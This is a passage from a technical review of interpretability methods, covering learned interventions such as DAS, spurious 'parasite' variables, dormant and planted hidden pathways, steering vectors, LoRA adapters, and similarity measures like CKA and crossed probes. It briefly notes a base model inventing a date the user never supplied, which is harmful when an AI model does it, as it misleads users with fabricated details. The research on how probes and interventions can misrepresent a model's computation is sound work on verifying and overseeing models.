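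Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a map exists under fairly mild conditions. Suppose a swap shifts the state along the steering direction by k times the difference along the separating direction. The factor k must be large enough that a swap between classes changes the output, and small enough that a swap within a class doesn't. For example, suppose the gender values lie between 0.9 and 1.1 in size and the number coordinate is −0.5, with the verb reliably singular below −0.1 and reliably plural above 0.1. Genders in different classes differ by at least 1.8, and the shift must exceed 0.6 to make the verb plural, so k must be greater than 1/3. Genders in the same class differ by at most 0.2, and the shift must stay below 0.4 to keep the verb singular, so any k between 1/3 and 2 works. The theorem requires that this range isn't empty and that the two directions aren't parallel. A second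 theorem covers rotations, under stricter conditions.

### Parasites in trained language models

Real models can meet these conditions without an added neuron. Most can probably separate inputs by gender and by many other properties irrelevant to the task. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation to look for parasites. The map rotates the hidden state and then applies a linear map to just two of the rotated coordinates.

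They trained this map on Pythia-1B to make a subject's gender control the verb's number, and it had a strong effect on new sentences, larger than that of a rotation. They measured how much a swap raises the odds of the predicted verb form relative to the original one. In Qwen2-1.5B, the extended map raised these odds about 17-fold at its best layer and a rotation about 8-fold. In GPT-2 Medium, the extended map raised them roughly 12-fold and a rotation roughly 13-fold. Rotations may therefore find parasites too, although Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave that question open. On genuine subject-verb agreement, the extended map raised the odds about 74-fold in Pythia-1B. These figures are not accuracies, because a large change in odds doesn't always change the most likely word.

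Nobody would believe that gender controls verb number in English, so this parasite is harmless. The second case is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and an established benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that models do this with a carry variable. If so, replacing the carry in "27 and 64" with the carry from "18 and 11" should change the answer from 91 to 81. The extended map could produce this effect reliably, but rotations could not.

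Sutter, Yao and colleagues give three reasons to think that the learned map had found a variable the model does not use. One is that they could retrain the map so that the carry changed the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for each number. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 3 when there is a carry. Success with 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model has a carry variable, since the method would probably have succeeded either way.

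They also moved hidden states to points across the map's two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answer changed. Ordinary prompts with and without a carry formed two clusters, both in a region where the answer stayed the same. Moving along the line between the clusters did not change the answer, but moving at right angles to it added or subtracted 10. For genuine number agreement, by contrast, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

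Finally, Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the plane from the hidden state. Accuracy at addition fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. Later layers might have compensated for the loss, as they acknowledge, so this is the weakest of the three results.

The plot of the plane is the most direct evidence because it shows where ordinary inputs lie in relation to the swap's effects. It also matters because "causally unrelated" has no exact definition. Gender and verb number are unrelated in English grammar, but a carry should change the tens digit, so only evidence from inside the model can show whether the two directions are connected in the model. This evidence doesn't rule out a carry variable in another form, such as a nonlinear one.

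### Restrictions and tests, and what they cost

Restricting φ to rotations rules out the construction used in the first theorem and makes it harder for a learned intervention to succeed through variables the model does not use. But researchers may then miss variables the model does use, and a successful rotation may still be unfaithful.

Researchers could instead try maps of increasing complexity and report the simplest one that works. In the largest Pythia model, one- and two-layer nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy only as training advanced, so the complexity required reflected something the model had learned. But this method shows how accuracy changes with complexity, without settling whether the model uses the variable. Even very simple maps can find variables the model does not use, so restricting complexity is not enough to rule them out.

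*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) seeks a principled restriction on learned maps by studying which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve an abstraction, given the blocks of the representation that correspond to the abstraction's variables. The theory assumes that the algorithm, the blocks and the abstraction are known. It therefore identifies which maps preserve the abstraction once a network matches the algorithm, but it doesn't establish whether a network implements the algorithm.

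Testing on new kinds of examples is more useful for detecting memorised tables. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter Pythia. The trained model still aligned perfectly with a nonlinear map and reasonably well with a linear one. However, a failure to align can have several causes. Even with shared names, one of five training runs of that model produced a network that solved the task, but they found no map that aligned it, perhaps because they had not tuned the map's training.

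A learned intervention can work on new words even when it relies on a variable the model does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B short reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and trained a map to make the noun's topic, food or entertainment, control the sentiment the model reported. On test reviews whose nouns and adjectives were all new, swapping topics raised the probability of the predicted sentiment relative to the other by a factor of about 37. The intervention generalises because a direction that separates food from entertainment also applies to new foods.

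The addition experiment shows that a nonsense rule is a better control for parasites. Researchers train the same kind of map on the same inputs but ask for an output that no reasonable algorithm would produce. This is the causal counterpart of a control task, and it has a similar limitation. If the nonsense rule works, the original success is no longer evidence that the model uses the original variable, but the model may still use it. Researchers also have to choose a nonsense rule that is as easy to satisfy as the real one.

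An untrained network is a weaker control here. To find a variable the model does not use, a learned map needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output sensibly. A model may acquire both in training without ever connecting them, so the map could fail on the untrained network and succeed on the trained one even though the model never uses the variable.

### Joining an old distinction to a new output

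Parasites suggest that a separating intervention may do something between revealing a distinction and creating one. The base model may already represent the distinction, and the trained component may only connect it to an output.

A LoRA adapter can make a behaviour depend on a difference that the base model never connected to it. For an input x, a rank-1 adapter adds (a·x)b to a weight matrix's output. The adapter can create a new connection because training sets a and b independently, just as an invertible linear map can use different directions for r and w.

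In the Latent Critic, for example, the base model might mark a date as invented without copying that information to the end of the tool call. An attention adapter could copy it there and connect it to the label "ungrounded". A linear probe at that position would then improve greatly, as the actual probe did. In this case, the base model would have made the comparison, and the adapter would have copied the result to a position where there was no faint signal to amplify.

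It would be fair to say that the base model distinguished supplied dates from invented ones, but wrong to say that this distinction normally influenced its output.

Researchers can separate these claims by training a probe on the base model and then shifting the model's states along the probe's direction. If the probe can decode the distinction, but the shift changes only the adapted model's label and not what the base model writes, the adapter probably created the connection between the distinction and the label. This conclusion is tentative because the probe might have found a direction that only correlates with the one the model uses.

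Using DAS to change the states would bring back the parasite problem. A trained swap could combine two directions, one that separates conversations with a date from those without and one that makes the model ask questions, and score well even if the two never interact. In this case, the rule "ask if the date is missing" already fails to describe the base model's ordinary behaviour, because the model invented a date when the user had given none.

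## Interventions that succeed by a route the model does not take

When an intervention has the predicted effect, it may have worked through the network's normal computation or through a pathway that ordinary text never activates. A parasite feature works in the second way, changing the model's answer through a difference that the model normally ignores.

### Joining an ignored signal to an unused path

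Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a single direction can change a model's output by a route the model does not normally use. Such a patch works only if the inputs differ along the direction and later layers respond to movement along it. These two properties can come from unrelated components of the direction. Inputs differ along the disconnected component, but no later layer responds to it. Later layers would respond to the dormant component, but its value is nearly the same for all ordinary inputs. Because the direction is the sum of the two, the difference along the disconnected component makes the patch move the state along the dormant one as well, and later layers respond to that movement.

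Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. An input x gives the hidden state (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The first coordinate is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the signal. A base input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the third coordinate had been copied from the source.

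Transformers can have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward block computes 3,072 intermediate numbers and then multiplies them by a matrix with only 768 outputs. The matrix's nullspace, the set of directions that have no effect on the block's output, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total.

Makelov and colleagues tested for this problem on sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, then name John again as the giver of something and break off before the recipient. GPT-2 small completes them with "Mary". Earlier research had traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 sits between these two groups and contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used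 distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction to patch, to look for name order first in that block and then in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means no preference remains on average.

| Patch | Fall in preference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, all 3,072 numbers | −8 | 0.0 |
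| Feed-forward block, learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Copying all of the feed-forward block's activations made the model slightly more confident in the right name, so the block does not normally pass on the name order. But copying only the learned direction had a large effect, most of which depended on its nullspace part. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, so finding such a direction in the block is no evidence that training gave the block any role in the task. In the residual stream, removing the ignored part of the learned direction made little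 difference, and they consider that direction largely faithful to the model's computation.

The fact-editing method ROME changes a fact, such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in, by adding a rank-1 matrix to the output matrix of one feed-forward block. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on that matrix would have the same form, so results about these edits bear directly on adapters. Other researchers had found that the edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate the edits in layers 20 to 35 by moving the block's intermediate state along one direction, and the effect almost disappeared when they removed the part of that direction in the output matrix's nullspace. A low-rank update can evidently use information that the original matrix discards, so its success at a layer does not show that the layer stored the fact.

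### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that nothing keeps the differences between ordinary inputs out of the nullspace, so even a faithful direction will usually lie partly in it and lose some of its effect when that part is removed. They show this on the copying network with the third coordinate, (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing its nullspace part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 then raises the output only to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full change.

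The 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length, as Wu and colleagues do. They say that rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, would make the loss larger, but in this network rescaling restores the full effect, and the output is 5 again. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful direction. Only one direction in this network affects the output, so every other direction becomes a multiple of it once its nullspace part is removed. The test therefore cannot identify the faithful direction here, with or without rescaling. The comparison is more informative in GPT-2, because the output matrix has 768 dimensions and patching the whole block supports the same conclusion.

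Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The learned direction flipped 4.2% of answers, whereas the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right and their own work with DAS often produces figures around 85%. They read 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued against judging by flipped answers, because several parts of the model contribute to the answer and three parts with effects of this size would be enough to flip it.

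It is harder to decide what should count as the true explanation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the coordinate system turns the copying network's illusory direction into the one that carries the signal. They also accept that the feed-forward block could contain two groups of directions that both carry name order and cancel each other out. They think this is unlikely, because their reasoning implies that almost every block between two communicating parts of a model would have to contain such a pair. Wu and colleagues would see a well-documented case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

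Both positions are reasonable if they answer different questions. A dormant path is a real property of the weights, and finding one shows what the model can do under intervention. It doesn't show that the model takes that path on ordinary text, which a claim about what the base model already does would have to establish.

### States that the network would not produce

A dormant direction has an effect only when it takes a value it never has on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues studied how often interventions create such unnatural states in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025). They tested DAS, adding a difference between two averages, and replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds each state from a small number of learned features). They compared the resulting states with natural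 ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance one set of points would have to move to match another. For all three interventions, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states.

It is hard to combine coordinates from different natural states without sometimes producing a state outside the natural set. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes for which this cannot happen are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

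An intervention that moves a state outside its natural distribution is often harmless. Later layers may be unaffected by movement in that direction, or may respond only to the sign of a value whose size has changed. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output when active. Such a divergence undermines the claim that the model normally works the way the intervention suggests, but not the claim that the intervention controls the output.

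One of their examples uses the simplest kind of steering vector. A state has four coordinates and feeds three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if its units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states, and the difference between the class averages is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
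|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) + v | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) + v | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Adding v changes both B answers to A. For (0, 0, 1, 1), it works through u₁, which also produces one of the natural A answers. For (0, 0, 1, 0), it works only through u₃, which is inactive on all four natural states. The same vector can therefore work by a natural route on one input and by a route that none of the natural states use on another, and its success rate would be 100% either way.

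Grant and colleagues suggest moving a steered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states and checking whether the effect survives. In this example, the effect through u₃ disappears. But the check is too strict, because the effect through an ordinary unit disappears too. For both steered states, the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network classifies as B.

A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the steered state gives the answer A in most contexts but a third answer, C, when a context signal lies between 0.75 and 1. Without the steering, a signal in that range would be too weak to produce C. Ruling this out would mean testing every context.

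To keep patched states closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS, the counterfactual-latent loss. If a patch is supposed to produce a state in which one variable has the value u and another the value w, they average natural states that have those values. Calling this average h_CL and the patched state ĥ, the penalty is

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

A small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering interchange accuracy. On an artificial ten-class task, a version applied to each variable separately cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions learned with this version also transferred better to classes outside the training data. But the penalty reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues say they have no principled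 way to tell the two apart. The penalty can help with hidden pathways only if the states that use them lie unusually far from natural ones.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines instead the size of an intervention's effect. Intervening on a direction found by DAS often changes the output more than whole-state patching, which copies the entire hidden state, including that direction. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of whole-state patching. If these scores measured what the network itself computes, part of the state would be contributing more than the whole state.

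Suppose Δ is the difference between the source state and the base state, and w is the gradient, with respect to the state, of the log odds of the source answer over the base answer. To first order, moving the state by s changes the log odds by w·s, so patching the whole state changes them by w·Δ. If Δ is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to this total. If one part has 3 times the total effect, the other parts together must have −2 times the total effect.

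Take Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 4.9), so that the whole state has an effect of 1. Now split Δ into two perpendicular parts:

(1, 0) = (0.6, 0.49) + (0.4, −0.49)

The effect of (0.6, 0.49) is 0.6 + 0.49 × 4.9 = 3.0, and that of (0.4, −0.49) is 0.4 − 2.4 = −2.0. Changing the input never moves the second coordinate, but patching only one part moves it by 0.49. Patching the other part too would move it back. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the diagonal still has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this last case.

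Training with cross-entropy, the −log p loss that DAS normally uses, favours such parts. This loss reaches zero only when the model is certain of the source answer. Even replacing the entire input rarely makes the model certain, so the loss keeps falling as the learned direction pushes the output further. If every example has the same gradient direction, the largest possible effect of a single direction is

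½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state, where θ is the angle between w and the average Δ. The best direction lies halfway between the two. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last hidden state before the output, for which the formula gives 3.3.

At that last state, whole-state patching has the same effect as replacing the whole input, because the answer depends on nothing else. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this the total effect, T. They trained DAS there in 14 models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters, which gave 1,168 usable combinations of model and task. With a cross-entropy loss, the learned direction's effect exceeded T in 1,103 of them, and each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. When they started from the same initial directions and changed only the loss, to the squared difference between the patch's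 effect and T, the median distance from T was 3.0%. Most of the excess therefore comes from the cross-entropy objective.

Testing on new examples does not expose this problem. On the test prompts of RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities and other entities, cross-entropy DAS exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where any direction could reliably do so. The excess is about the same for all examples, so it carries over to new ones.

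Deeper inside the network, researchers have to measure the effect of the whole state at each location. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models, and DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. In one film review, patching the whole state at the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had an effect of about 0.1T, while patching the learned direction had an effect of 0.86T. Holding all later attention patterns at their values from the unpatched run removed 89% of the learned direction's effect, so the direction evidently worked mainly by changing how strongly later tokens attended to the word.

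At 4,300 places, DAS had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04T. They again depended on the loss. Training towards T still gave larger effects than patching the whole state, since a single place normally produces only part of T. Training towards the effect of the whole state at that place gave effects close to it.

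Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check in three steps for anyone reporting a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and use the larger contribution as the reference.
2. Divide the learned effect by the reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
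3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

They also advise repeating the learned patch with attention fixed, to see how much of the effect depends on it.

The check would have flagged the feed-forward direction in GPT-2, which has an effect of 46.7% against −8% for the whole block. But the check compares only the sizes of effects. In the copying network, the illusory direction would pass because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%, so a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that a direction is wrong.

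### Planting a hidden pathway

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which successful interventions used a hidden pathway, so it is hard to test a method for identifying those interventions. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways of their own in four language models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small and two sizes of Pythia, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their benchmark has 928 configurations and about 1.4 million interventions. In one task the model chooses between "is" and "are", and in the other it continues sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

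Each planted unit computes ReLU(u·x − b), where x is the input to a later feed-forward block and u is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value that u·x takes on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs zero on all of these prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but an intervention that pushes x far enough along u activates it. To test whether a successful intervention depended on the planted units, Liu and Chen switched them off and checked whether the answer flipped back.

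The planted units act through four kinds of pathway. Three involve abnormal activity in individual units. In these, the planted units write directly to the residual stream, drive one existing neuron, or drive 64. The fourth drives 128 neurons but keeps each within its normal range, so only their combination is unusual.

Distance from natural states was a poor indicator that a patch had succeeded through a planted pathway. Liu and Chen measured how far each patched state was from its nearest natural neighbour, and how far it was from the flat surface that best fits the natural states around it (a local PCA). When they used these distances to detect successes that relied on a planted pathway, the AUROC was only 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task, which is below chance, and never exceeded 0.62 on the verb task. The successes that used a planted pathway were often closer to natural states than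 the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change is enough to trigger a planted pathway, whereas changing the answer by the normal route often takes a larger one. This is evidence against the idea that keeping patched states close to natural ones is enough to rule out hidden pathways.

Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at what happens after the intervention. It first records the range of every later feed-forward neuron at the last token, over natural runs that end in the same answer. It then repeats the intervention while forcing each neuron to stay within its range. If D is the difference in log odds between the two answers after the intervention, and D_c is the same difference with the neurons restricted, the score is

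max(0, sign(D) × (D − D_c)) / median natural |D|

Suppose the model favours "she" by 4 after the intervention but by only 1 when the neurons are restricted, and its typical preference on natural prompts is 3. The score is then (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so abnormal activity accounted for a preference as large as the model's typical one.

For pathways that push individual units out of their normal range, this score had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model and on both tasks, partly because the test looks for exactly this kind of activity. For pathways that keep every unit in its normal range, the AUROC in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Another version, which first moves the later activity towards nearby natural examples, raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but it stayed near chance on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57).

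The benchmark also shows that DAS can learn to rely on a hidden pathway when one is available. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that contained planted pathways of the three more visible kinds. On the pronoun task, the planted units supplied more than half of the preference in 81–100% of DAS's successes. On the verb task, where the natural signal is stronger, this was true of at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of such successes on GPT-2's pronoun task from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When Liu and Chen kept the penalty but barred DAS from the main directions that carry the natural signal, DAS succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its remaining pronoun successes still relied mostly on planted units.

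The problem looked rare in models without planted pathways. Liu and Chen counted how many successful interventions had a score above 1. For whole-state patching, differences of means and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes did in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B. The exception was DAS that could not use the main direction of variation or the direction it would normally find. On the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of the 154 successes of this restricted DAS, or about 30%, had a score above 1. All 49 came from patches at the last token that pushed ordinary neurons outside their normal range. The same restriction in Pythia-6.9B produced 2,232 successes over three tasks, none with a score above 1.

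Without planted units, there is no way to confirm that the Qwen cases used a mechanism the model normally doesn't. The low rates elsewhere are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the test misses some hidden pathways. On planted pathways, a score above 1 caught 80–94% of the cases with abnormal individual units, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed in range. The test also restricts only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it can miss routes that run through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that holding attention fixed removed 58% of DAS's total excess over whole-state patching. The 0.8% rate therefore applies to only one kind of hidden pathway, on three simple tasks.

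### What this means for steering vectors and adapters

Patching at least uses activations from a real run, whereas adding a steering vector may produce a state that no text would produce in the base model. This happens in the earlier sign-agreement example, where the vector changes the ReLU unit's possible outputs from 1, 3 or 5 to 0 or 2. Raising the zeros to 1, the lowest natural value, increases the score of the two "differ" states from 3 to 5, which is also the score of one "agree" state. The original classifier can then no longer separate the two labels, so the separation depended on an output of 0, which the unit never produces in the base model.

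The same test would also flag the earlier example in which the vector amplifies an existing difference. The frozen unit is inactive without the vector, so keeping it at its natural value of 0 removes the difference. But only in that example could a linear probe find the distinction before steering. So if a steering vector works through a hidden pathway, the base model does not normally produce the separation, but it may or may not have already represented the distinction.

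Neither whole-state patching nor Hidden-Pathway Contribution applies directly to a trained detector. Whole-state patching needs a natural run that contains the new state, and most steered states have no such run. Hidden-Pathway Contribution needs natural runs with the same answer. The Latent Critic, an adapter that flags details the user never gave, can answer "ungrounded" at the trigger token, but its base model was never trained to do so. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that their numbers don't carry over from patching to steering. Their point about objectives probably does carry over, since the Truthfulness Separator Vector minimises the same kind of log loss as cross-entropy DAS.

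With adapters, whether a state is natural depends on which model is meant. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh patched the Latent Critic by copying states between ordinary runs of the adapted model. Those states were natural for that model, so the experiment is a fair test of how the critic produces its verdict. But the base model may never produce similar states, and a route that is normal with the adapter attached could be dormant without it.

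Whole-state patching could at least provide a benchmark for claims about the base model. Researchers would run the base model on two conversations that differ only in whether the user gave a date. At the tokens where the conversations differ, they would copy the complete hidden states from one run into the other and measure how much the model's odds of asking for the date change. They would then add the trained vector at the same tokens. If the vector changed the odds three times as much, two thirds of its effect would need an explanation other than the model's normal use of the date. If copying the states had no effect but adding the vector had a large one, the vector's effect would not be evidence that the base model uses those states to decide whether to ask.

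## Comparing a model's geometry before and after adaptation

The most direct way to see what an adapter changed is to run the base and adapted models on the same texts and compare their hidden states. This doesn't require intervening in either model's computation. Choosing a measure is hard because the usual similarity measures can miss a new distinction almost completely, and can also show a large change where a linear probe would find none.

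### What the similarity measures detect

Let X be a table of the base model's states at one layer, with one row per text and one column per coordinate, and let Y be the same table for the adapted model. Subtracting each column's average removes any shift that all the texts share. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tables match after a rotation, a reflection or a change of overall scale. It is 0 if no coordinate in one table correlates with any coordinate in the other.

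Procrustes distance comes from rotating one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measuring the gap that remains:

D² = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2S

Here Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and S is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY (the amounts by which that matrix stretches space along its main directions). Researchers often scale both tables to the same size first, so that differences in overall scale don't affect the comparison.

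Principal angles compare two subspaces, such as those spanned by the 50 directions along which each model's states vary most. If the columns of P and the columns of R form orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of PᵀR. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction. The angles don't depend on how the states are arranged within each subspace, so an adapter could rearrange the classes within the subspace without changing any angle.

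Suppose the base model's states vary along only one coordinate, which has a variance of 100 and is unrelated to the class. The adapter adds a second coordinate, +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A linear probe goes from chance to perfect accuracy, but CKA is still 100² / (100 × √(100² + 1²)), or 0.99995. The squared Procrustes distance is 1 per text, about 1% of the total variance.

Now suppose the base model already has both coordinates, and the adapter only divides the irrelevant one by 100. CKA falls to 0.02, but the change is an invertible affine map, so a linear probe can still find exactly what it could before. CKA and Procrustes distance both give more weight to directions with more variance, so they describe the overall geometry of the states and can provide very little information about one particular distinction.

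| Effect of the adapter on the states | CKA and Procrustes distance | New linear probe | Old probe, ranking of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same vector to all | No change | No change | No change |
| Rotates all | No change | No change | May fail |
| Stretches one direction | Large change if that direction has much of the variance | No change, given enough data | May change |
| Adds a small new feature | Almost no change | May improve greatly | No change if the feature is at right angles to the probe's weights |

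A comparison of vision models by Shkolnikov (2026) shows that CKA and probe results can be only loosely related. Shkolnikov used linear probes on frozen states from eight models to estimate how far finger joints were bent in photographs of hands. Across the 28 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the difference in probe performance was 0.03. SigLIP 2 and CLIP, for example, had a CKA of 0.41, but their R² (the share of variation that a probe predicts) differed by 0.008. The pairs were few and shared models, so the study could have missed a moderate correlation. The models were also trained separately, so the result might not hold for a base model and its adapted version.

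### Testing each model's probe on the other

A crossed probe test compares how the base and adapted models represent one distinction, rather than comparing their whole sets of states. Researchers train one linear probe on the base model's states and another on the adapted model's, then apply each, unchanged, to the other model's states for new examples. AUROC is a suitable metric because it stays the same when every example's probe score shifts by the same amount.

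| Base probe on adapted states | Adapted probe on base states | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Both models carry the distinction along similar directions |
| Works | Fails | The old direction survives, but the adapted probe relies on one the adapter added |
| Fails | Works | The adapter disrupted what the base probe relied on and left, or emphasised, another direction that the base model already had |
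| Fails | Fails | The adapter encoded the distinction anew or moved it to a different direction |

A probe trained on the base model can work on the adapted model's states even if the adapter wrote a new answer along an old direction. Testing the adapted model's probe on the base model's states avoids this problem, because the probe is only a list of weights and the states come from the base model alone. If the probe works on new examples, the base model's states were linearly separable before adaptation. If it does better than the base model's own probe, that probe must have missed a usable direction, perhaps because it had too little data.

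The Latent Critic could be tested this way with little work. If the probe trained on its adapted states still scored close to 0.915 on the frozen states for unfamiliar tools, that would be strong evidence that the adapter amplified an existing signal. A score near the frozen-state probe's 0.616 would not settle whether the adapter created the signal or rotated one that was already there.

One can try to undo a rotation by estimating it as Q on unrelated text, then repeat the test. However, *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a study of probe transfer between different models, reports that better alignment does not mean better transfer. If the test still fails after this correction, the failure is therefore still weak evidence that the base model lacked the distinction.

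Published tests more often train probes on a base model and apply them to its successor than the reverse. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that contain equally alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". Tsatsos then applied them to two successors of each model, one fine-tuned to follow instructions and the other on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction between the average safe and average unsafe state had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

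The angle between old and new directions is a poor measure of how much separation a probe has lost. After a rotation of 30°, a probe along the old direction still captures 87% of the distance between the class averages, because cos 30° is 0.87. How well it separates the classes depends on that distance relative to the spread of scores within each class, which can also shrink. In the models trained on reasoning, the rotation alone would have left 82–86% of the separation, but the old probes kept 88–98%. The safety direction had also rotated about as far as 38 control directions unrelated to safety.

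Tsatsos's transferred probes responded partly to whether a request sounded harmful. On a second set of prompts, they flagged 29–42% of requests that sounded harmful but were benign. The successor models were also trained much more heavily than a small adapter usually is, and without the reverse test, the results don't show whether that training added anything.

### Existing features that become sharper

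The clearest geometric evidence for strengthening comes from Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with the starting month's number and the offset summing to at most 96. The base model answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of questions overall. A LoRA adapter trained on sums up to 24 raised overall accuracy to 71.9%.

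Earlier work had found that the model handles such questions with the same circular features it uses for ordinary addition. A circle of period T places the number n at

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

so that with T = 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 share a point. Todd and colleagues trained linear probes to find these circles in plain addition problems, then measured how closely the states for month questions fitted them. After fine-tuning, the fit for the sum at layer 18 rose by an average of 0.23 in R² for periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. For other periods the average change was about 0.04. A feature built specially for months might have had a period of 12, so the pattern suggests that training sharpened circles the model already had.

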